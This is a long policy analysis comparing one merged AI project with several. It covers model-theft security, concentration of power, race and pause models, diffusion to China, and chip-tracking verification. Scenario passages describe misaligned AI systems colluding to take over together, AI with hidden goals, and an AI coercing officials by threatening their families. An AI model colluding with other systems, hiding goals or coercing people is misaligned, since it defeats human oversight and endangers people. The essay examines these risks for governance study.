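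A critic commenting on Forethought's note answered that companies had shared little safety research of practical use. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the critic added that several companies were selling models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. One of the note's authors agreed that this counted against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a more encouraging example. Companies sometimes compete on safety, but so far the pressure to do so looks weak.

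Merging the American developers could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, but China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. One of the authors thinks the case for a joint American and Chinese project is probably stronger than the case for an American merger, because the US government can regulate a race between American companies but not a race with China. However, the authors think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to a joint project.

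### Would one project be slower?

Some readers of the note expect a single project to slow AI progress enormously, and consider that the best reason to have one. Nuclear history is inconclusive on this. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it was largely a new effort rather than a merger of competitors. Fusion research looks more relevant. One commenter argued that the field learned quickly in the 1960s, when many groups were trying different reactors, and made very little progress once most of the money went to a single design, the tokamak. Another replied that the magnets, materials and electronics of the time weren't good enough for any design, so the difficulty of fusion probably caused the concentration of funding.

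A monopoly could also develop AI faster than the developers it replaced. It could charge more for its models, pay its researchers less because they could not leave for a rival, and spend the extra money on chips.

Going slowly is valuable if it comes from caution. A project that loses six months to paperwork is no more careful about safety than a faster one, and its lead over China shrinks by six months. One author opposes this kind of untargeted delay because it makes a project less competent at the work that reduces risk.

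### Stealing from one project or several

An attacker who wants to steal a frontier model only has to break into one of the projects that have one. In an example from the comments, an attacker has a 50% chance of success against a single project. If there are three projects with separate defences and the chance against each is still 50%, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of stealing at least one model. If the attacker has to divide its effort and the chance against each falls to 33%, the chance of stealing at least one is still 70%. Three projects would together be as safe as the single one if the attacker's chance against each were about 21%.

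This calculation favours a merger, but it assumes that merging would not change the size of the project or the attacker's motivation. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy could bribe or blackmail. If the government merged them and hired enough people to beat China, the project might have 1,000. China might also attack harder and sooner, before the project had finished building its defences.

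Another commenter objected that the fair comparison is between projects with equally capable models. A model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, they argued, and a single project would protect it better. An author replied that if Washington put everything into one project, Beijing would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered above all else and that the United States meant to dominate. That seems right about China, but much less so about criminals and smaller states, which aren't in the race. A merger would therefore probably do more to keep models away from criminals and smaller states than from China.

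The authors claim only that several projects could be secure enough, not that they would be as secure as one. One author expects that the American government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and maybe level five, of the five-level security scale. Most companies are at level two or three, so this would be a very large improvement, and the government would have to start well before the models became dangerous.

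### Concentration of power

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the best for itself, leaving everyone else with much less influence over later events. A single project would also be closer to the government and probably less independent of it, because a president has limited time for AI projects and would give one project more attention than each of five. Having no competitors would make it easier for a few insiders to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

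Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who accept all this but think a merger is inevitable, either because training will become too expensive for more than one project or because an intelligence explosion will put one company far ahead. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both survive. A government could also limit the leading company's advantage by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) used for its best one. That would work only if the government acted while it was still stronger than the company.

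Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure either way. They would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation couldn't restrain racing companies, if China responded less than they expect, or if someone designed checks that a monopoly couldn't ignore once it was powerful. They also think that designing either arrangement well matters more than which one governments choose. One of them, it seems, later became more worried about racing and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

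### Repeated draws

The note omits an argument that its authors agree is important. A critic adapted Bostrom's urn analogy so that each ball is an AGI and some are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance of drawing a misaligned one, even if nobody is racing.

Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe unless something stops it. If five projects fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 23%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five projects fail or none does, and that chance is only 5%, the same as for one project.

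| Projects | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One, with a 5% risk | 5% |
| Two, independent, 5% each | 10% |
| Five, independent, 5% each | 23% |
| Five, 5% each, half of it from flaws they share | 14% |
| Five, 5% each, perfectly correlated | 5% |
| Five, independent, four with a 2% risk and one with 17% | 23% |
| One, badly managed, with a 15% risk | 15% |

Real developers' mistakes are probably partly correlated. That correlation weakens the repeated-draws argument, but it also weakens the pluralists' claim that several developers will catch each other's mistakes.

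Differences in how careful companies are have little effect on the total risk, but they affect which companies regulators should worry about. In the example with one careless company, the average risk is still 5% and the total is still about 23%, but without that company the total would be 8%. Stopping that company would remove most of the risk without a merger, whereas a merger that put its managers in charge would leave a risk of 17%.

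A single project could also be worse run than the companies it replaced. It would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each of them to pose as much total risk as five independent projects, or nearly three times as dangerous if half the risk came from shared flaws. If the risks were perfectly correlated, any decline in management would make merging the projects more dangerous than keeping them separate. One commenter expected a large decline, predicting that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them.

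The total risk also depends on how many generations of models each project trains, because each generation carries its own risk. If that risk were an independent 5% each time, one project that trained five generations would face a total risk of 23%, and five independent projects that did the same would face 72%. A merger helps most if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models than the separate projects would have, and uses the safe ones to make the next generation less risky. The critic wanted a single project for this reason.

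### Is one bad system enough?

All these figures are for a failure that would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it. Whether other AI could stop it depends on how hard it is to cause serious harm compared with preventing it (the balance between offence and defence).

The critic thinks attackers have the advantage. If two groups had equal resources, and one wanted to destroy humanity while the other wanted to protect it, humanity would lose, because people die easily and can't be restored from a copy. A misaligned AI might not need to kill many of them, because it could threaten the families of a few important people. The critic thinks an aligned AI that arrived three months earlier wouldn't help much unless it took control of everyone else's AI development.

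One author replied that a single good project could do as much to save the world as a bad one could do to ruin it. A good project might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, which would change how every company and regulator behaved. If five independent projects each have a 40% chance of solving alignment, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 1% chance that all five do. With a single project, both chances are 40%. Five projects are therefore far better than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but far worse if a single failure is enough to destroy everyone.

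In the 5% example, five independent projects would be as safe as one if the healthy systems contained a failure about 78% of the time. The threshold is almost the same if half the risk comes from shared flaws, because there would be fewer failures to contain, but no healthy system would be left to contain the shared ones.

Nobody knows whether AI could contain other AI that reliably. The author who defended having several projects thought that was the better approach for the next few years, but that a single project could easily become better once AI was superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the best number of projects may fall as AI improves. Governments would then have to close or merge companies just as those companies were becoming most powerful.

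### Can anyone hold a single project in check?

Someone who is sure that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe might still oppose merging the projects if nobody could control the people in charge of the merged one. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone could control those people and about the balance between offence and defence.

| | A single project can be held in check | It can't |
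|---|---|---|
| **One bad system is enough** | One project | A pause, or a few projects under strict licences |
| **Other systems can contain it** | The number matters less than how well the projects are run | Many projects |

The two camps are at opposite corners of the table. People in the top right corner have the hardest choice, and many supporters of a pause seem to be there. A few licensed projects would give them fewer draws without putting all the models in one place, but they would still have to trust whoever issued the licences.

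The choice between one project and many also depends on how much weight each danger gets. One commenter complained that Forethought's conclusion depended entirely on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Concentrated power is a human problem only if humans control the AI, and the commenter would rather have almost any group of people in charge than lose control altogether. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. On that estimate, even a merger that eliminated the risk would reduce it by less than 10 percentage points, and a similar increase in the risk of an equally bad dictatorship would cancel the benefit. On an estimate of 50%, a merger could reduce the risk by much more.

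They replied that a higher estimate wouldn't settle the question, because a merger might worsen the race with China and so increase the risk of takeover. They also said it isn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The point about China is the better reply, but it applies mainly to a national project. The comparison of dictatorships is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks people can outlast a tyrant but not a hostile superintelligence.

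### Trying both structures in different futures

The Centre for Future Generations scenarios roughly test whether having one project or many is always safe. They vary in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and each has two endings. In four of the scenarios, the worse ending follows fairly directly from who builds the AI.

| Scenario | Speed | Who builds advanced AI | Worse ending |
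|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers, some with open weights | Researchers remove an open model's safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five American companies | The companies suspend services in Europe during a fight over regulation |
| Arms race | Fast | One state-backed project in each of the United States and China | China invades Taiwan, and automated forces escalate the war within seconds |
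| Take-off | Fast | Several companies, some with open weights | Misaligned AI systems take over together |

These scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely each outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations built them by combining nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and discarding combinations that seemed implausible or less useful to governments. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, and said this was not because they were unlikely. Open development therefore looks worse in the scenarios than it might be in reality.

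They are more useful for finding gaps in each side's argument. In the arms race scenario, the American government secretly brings three companies into one project to protect its lead. China finds out, merges its own companies and steals American model weights with an insider's help, just as the secure new data centres are almost finished. This is the kind of early attack that Hadshar and Davidson feared. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes a British government scenario in which national control also fails to end the race. The United States controls access to the best AI, but China is close behind, safety gets less attention, and the AI has hidden goals.

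The take-off scenario is a problem for pluralists because its advanced AI systems cooperate instead of keeping each other in check. Most of them are misaligned, but in different ways. They avoid open conflict for fear of destroying each other, then negotiate and build a successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. People have almost no part in the bargain. Several systems can protect humanity only if enough of them are on its side, and differences between their goals aren't sufficient.

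The same developers also produce the better take-off ending, in which AI continues to act broadly in people's interests and makes them much richer. In the remaining scenario, Diplomacy, a treaty licenses a few companies to build AI up to a limit that its members review every year. In one ending, this works because researchers first learn to detect deception in models and then to prevent it. In the other, researchers don't learn to do this, and American and Chinese companies keep improving models that their governments have agreed not to let them release. Both governments then put AI research agents to work on approved scientific projects in secure data centres, each hoping to get ahead before the two sides reconsider their agreement.

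## Why rivals race, and how long a lead or a pause lasts

The two governments in the Diplomacy scenario know that their AI may be unsafe, yet each keeps working on it, hoping to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of race, in which competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

### Trading safety for speed

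In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

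Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. Adding teams makes them all less careful, because a team that probably won't win has less to lose by being careless.

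The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. A higher μ lowers it, because precautions change a team's score by at most 1 and so matter less when capabilities vary widely. The one exception is that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is then 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

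The risk is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. With two bitter rivals and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

In the repeated-draws argument, more projects mean more chances of failure, but each project's risk stays fixed. In this model, by contrast, only the winner's AI matters, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous by making everyone less careful. If both effects are real, the earlier 23% for five independent projects is too low, because five rivals wouldn't each keep their risk at 5%.

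Nobody can measure μ for AI, so the direction of the model's effects is more useful than its percentages. The model also leaves out laws, customers and any chance to respond to a rival's actions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage.

### When rivals know how close they are

The team with the best score always wins that race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. Cutting corners to gain 0.1 is hardly worth the risk when *m* is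 1 but very tempting when *m* is 50, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

This changes the earlier result about information. Two states that learn they are far apart can both be careful, because cutting corners would probably not change who wins, but states that learn they are close compete harder. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer than knowing only one's own when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. They also find that both states take less care if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

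They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more to build one faster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of harmful secrecy is less convincing. They think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a missile race with the United States. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed something similar, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000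 missiles by 1965.

Armstrong and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each generation of language models largely is. If so, public rankings of closely matched developers may encourage them to cut corners. This would affect American companies more than China, because those companies are more closely matched with each other than with China. But rival states can hardly agree to stop without knowing what the other side is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy hinders trust.

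Other models deal with the gap between rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, a follower may agree to give up one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a deal can enforce itself because each side does better by keeping it. How long it would last depends on how quickly the follower could catch up if it changed its mind.

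### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November by an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how quickly that would be. A follower makes progress in two ways: through its own research, and through diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader. Gan writes this as:

follower's monthly progress = *r* + δ*G*

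Here *r* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy.

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader and advances at 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research (*r*) and 13.3 from diffusion (δ*G*, where *G* is the initial gap). At that speed, it is six months behind. If the leader halts and the follower's own research stays constant, diffusion slows as the gap narrows. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and advancing at only 7.5 points a month. It takes ln(1 + δ*G*/*r*)/δ months, or about 12, to catch up, so a leader can pause for longer than its lead before the follower draws level.

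In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Again, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Gan derived the 81% from two figures in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: an estimated American lead of four to eight months, and a guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculated how much diffusion would be needed for both to be true. In the simpler version, where the follower's own research stays constant, the answer is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. The 81% therefore follows from the AI Futures Project's judgement and can't be used as evidence for it.

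### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If the United States and China both pause, the gap between them stays the same. Gan's main result is that the agreement can still become harder to keep, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. A covert project that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. A breach of the agreement made to gain a decisive lead, usually in secret, is called a breakout. Faster research shortens the response window, which is the time the other country has to act after a breakout begins and before it is too late to recover.

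The shortest window the two countries can tolerate depends on what they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond, the country that broke out gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both would race. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0.

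Suppose inspectors discover a breakout in time with probability *q*. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from keeping to the pause once *q* reaches 32%. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each would pay up to that much for inspections that good. At the price Gan assumes, this would buy inspections that take an average of 18 months to discover a breakout. They have a 32% chance of finding it within 6.89 months, so the agreement needs a detection window at least that long.

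| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (each country pays at most 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

In Gan's example of a planned 36-month pause, the window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the example.

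| Change to the example | Last month at which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |

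Doubling the cost rules out an agreement because the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12, even on the first day. Halving it keeps the agreement going almost to the end, since by month 31.8 the pause will finish before a cheat could catch up. Verified safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous, and Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk by about a third. Both countries then value the agreement more, so they are less tempted to break it and willing to pay more for inspections.

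The window shrinks only because compute grows, so in this model the compute freeze that Forethought leaned towards would keep it from shrinking further. The freeze would be expensive for chipmakers and everyone who wants more of today's AI, but it might be cheaper than inspections that have to improve every month.

### Equal rivals have less time

LawAI, a think tank that works on AI and the law, argues that rough parity should make rival countries more willing to cancel a race together, because either could lose it. This is a good reason for equal rivals to sign an agreement, but Gan's model suggests that they would find it harder to keep one.

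A Chinese programme that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the American one would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at Gan's price no agreement could start. If the two countries were also equal in capability, one that cheated would immediately take the lead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead weren't dangerous. Both would cooperate until month 12.4 if a decisive lead required 12 months of full-speed progress, but they would never cooperate if it required only six.

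This raises doubts about Plan A, which would let China nearly catch up and then have both countries pause for five years from 2035. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts less than a third of that time, and less than half even with verified safety research. By the end of five years, the same equation gives a catch-up time of little more than a month, so for the pause to last that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. The comparison is loose because Gan's countries pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's would pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Plan A's inspected data centres would also make cheating harder, and nobody knows what they would cost in Gan's units.

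### How much rests on assumptions

The payoffs matter as much as the catch-up times, and Gan says no evidence guides two of the main inputs, how much a country values survival and how much it values control. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the AI Futures Project's figures imply about 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered a breakout in the early months would do better to wait than to join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible. An agreement could then work only from month 6.1, after safety research had made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. At 28%, the two countries would gain so little from a pause that they would abandon it almost immediately.

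In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a lasting defeat. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits the full 36 months, and the leader still reaches the level of top human experts first, at month 39.6. So being overtaken matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

Governments would probably want better inspections than the model requires. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating not worthwhile on average, but 68% of breakouts would still succeed. At Gan's price, inspections with a 90% chance of discovery would cost each country 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it would pay. A government that feared permanent defeat might refuse to sign long before month 18.9.

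The exact dates aren't reliable enough to plan a treaty around, because they come from one author's preprint and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. The general result is more reliable. As long as compute keeps growing and a covert project can use it, a breakout that starts later will catch up sooner. Doubling the time AI needs to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top experts only moves the date from month 18.9 to 19.1.

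### Could the United States slow down alone?

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that people were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. *America First*, an essay prompted by the Pacing the Frontier letter, argues that this is hard to reconcile with another common claim, that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. If they do, slower American progress would slow them too, without the need for a treaty. The essay calls this argument speculation.

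The AI Futures Project makes a more developed case for the United States slowing down first, on its own. If China didn't follow its example and came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. American companies can't yet keep their models safe from Chinese spies, so if they race to superhuman AI now, China may have it soon afterwards. Going slowly while improving their security could even increase their lead.

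The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to slow down. Companies could stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers. They could reserve large minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, such as 70% and 25%. They could do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Or outside assessors could cap the risk each company runs, for example at 1% a month. The project considers this last option ideal if governments can do it well.

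Gan simulated versions of these policies with China racing at full speed. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions. In the first column, the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI better than top human experts, perhaps because it uses that AI to stop the other. In the second, the other country's AI remains dangerous until it reaches the same level.

| American policy | Danger ends with the first country | Danger continues until both finish |
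|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halt for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Halt for 12 months, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on making AI more capable, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| AI research with older models only | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

A halt does little unless companies use it for safety research. Even then, the 12-month halt uses up the entire lead, whereas the policy of spending 5% on capability keeps China at least 4.5 months behind. In the first column, the last two policies are worse than racing because they slow the United States most when AI is already very capable. That gives China time to catch up, leaving two dangerous programmes instead of one. The AI Futures Project wants progress to be slowest at that stage because better AI makes each extra month of safety research more valuable.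 It would relax its risk limit if China sped up, which Gan's version doesn't allow for, but this would mean giving up the limit when it mattered most.

The second column is a serious problem for anyone who wants to slow down alone, because if American success can't make Chinese AI safe, none of these policies brings the risk below 86%. An agreement wouldn't necessarily solve this either. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk under the first assumption but 79% under the second, because China still has to finish developing its AI after the pause.

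All these results depend on how much of China's progress comes from diffusion from American developers. If the share is 61%, China can catch up with a halted leader in 9.1 months instead of 12. If it is 41%, China needs 7.6 months. If China relies entirely on its own research, it needs only six months, which is how far behind it is.

### What the evidence on diffusion shows

The most specific evidence comes from American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Google have condemned the same practice. If the accusation is true, the three developers thought Claude's answers were worth collecting on that scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved.

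*America First* says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but also notes that American developers now rely on techniques that Chinese developers pioneered. It suggests measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from American work, which nobody seems to have done rigorously.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would lag by 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow American work, which suggests less dependence than Gan assumes. If China lost four-fifths of its progress, it would fall further behind every month. If the lag instead settled at 13 or 14 months, Chinese developers could nearly keep pace on their own, and an American halt would gain little more than the length of the lead. But the estimate may only describe where China would be today, in which case it is easier to reconcile with Gan's assumption.

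Policy could also change how fast China catches up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant factor the United States can control. In Gan's model, halving the growth of China's research capacity would add 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion would add 2.9 months. These estimates don't contradict Chhabra, because the model leaves out how hard each reduction would be to achieve. Governments know how to block chip shipments, but a method is much harder to contain once thousands of researchers understand it.

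The United States could learn more by slowing down for a few months and watching how Chinese progress changed. Gan's equation implies that Chinese progress would slow by about a quarter within three months of an American halt. If it didn't slow at all, half of a six-month lead would be gone by then. But the measured lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023 without any halt, so a change that small could easily go unnoticed until most of the lead was gone.

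## Whether secret development could be detected

To find a rival's covert project, a government has to watch what goes into development, because the project wouldn't publish its models. Computing power is the easiest input to watch. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. The UN policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it.

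According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. So they need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part, because inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about.

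### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at linking many smaller sites into one training run, and smaller sites are harder to spot. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design the chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a licensed data centre. For chips already sold, they would start from customer records.

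Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to servers around the world, and the time each reply took would limit how far away the chip could be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the secret key that signs the replies could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Nvidia chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, but Scher and Thiergart think reliable location checks would probably need better protection against tampering. Counting chips by hand could begin immediately, without waiting for that protection.

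American export controls have tested chip tracking, and the results are discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips smuggled to China make up about 3% of the world's compute. Public allegations account for less than half of that. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists noticed between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, and acknowledges that it can't narrow this range with the available evidence. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such mismatches can expose a diversion, but often only after the chips are gone.

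One way a treaty would make chips easier to track is that smugglers would have to hide from both governments. So far they have had to hide only from the United States, because China doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts. But a government that meant to cheat would be much more capable than a smuggler. Inspectors would also need access to China's own factories. If Huawei made 4% as much compute as Nvidia, the most that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and hid half of it, the missing chips would equal 2% of Nvidia's output. Chipmaking tools are also hard to track. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after sale let Chinese factories keep restricted equipment running.

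### Looking for buildings and power

The largest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that analysts can see very large halls, rows of backup generators, cooling towers and electrical substations in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Repeated images also show how quickly a site is growing. At data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what the owners had announced.

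Satellites can't see the chips, however, so analysts can only roughly estimate a site's capacity. The study also concentrates on sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with nothing distinctive outside. A 50-megawatt site could still run about 35,000 H100 chips, since each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours, but would need 11 months to reach the 10²⁷ in MacAskill's draft treaty. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

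Public tracking is also far from complete. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that its database included 10% to 20% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in early 2025, and only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, since they have better satellites and can intercept communications, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

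### Going inside

Inspectors who were allowed into a data centre could count its chips, install cameras and return to check that no chips had been removed. This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspectors would learn where the declared chips are but not much about what they are doing, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Power use gives some clues, but they probably wouldn't be reliable if a government were trying to disguise the work.

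Inspectors could instead restrict what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous updates, while chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely in groups of, say, 128, but greatly limiting the connections between groups. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, sending one full update to another group at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Inspectors could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips, so the limit may soon stop being effective.

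### What inspections give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control agreements is that the information needed to reassure a rival can also help that rival win a war. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival also exposes too much, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

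Inspecting AI development risks exposing more than inspecting missiles does. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Data centres also contain customers' private information, secret training methods and sometimes military work. An enemy could use even a list of their addresses to choose bombing targets.

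Plan A's public research would leave fewer secrets for an inspector to steal, though not the weights or customers' data.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Engineers hope to avoid this trade-off with devices that reveal only whether an operator has followed the rules. Baker and colleagues describe three types.

| Device | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | What the chip has run, in the most detail | Neither side can be sure that a foreign chip is free of hidden changes, and old chips may need replacing |
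| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
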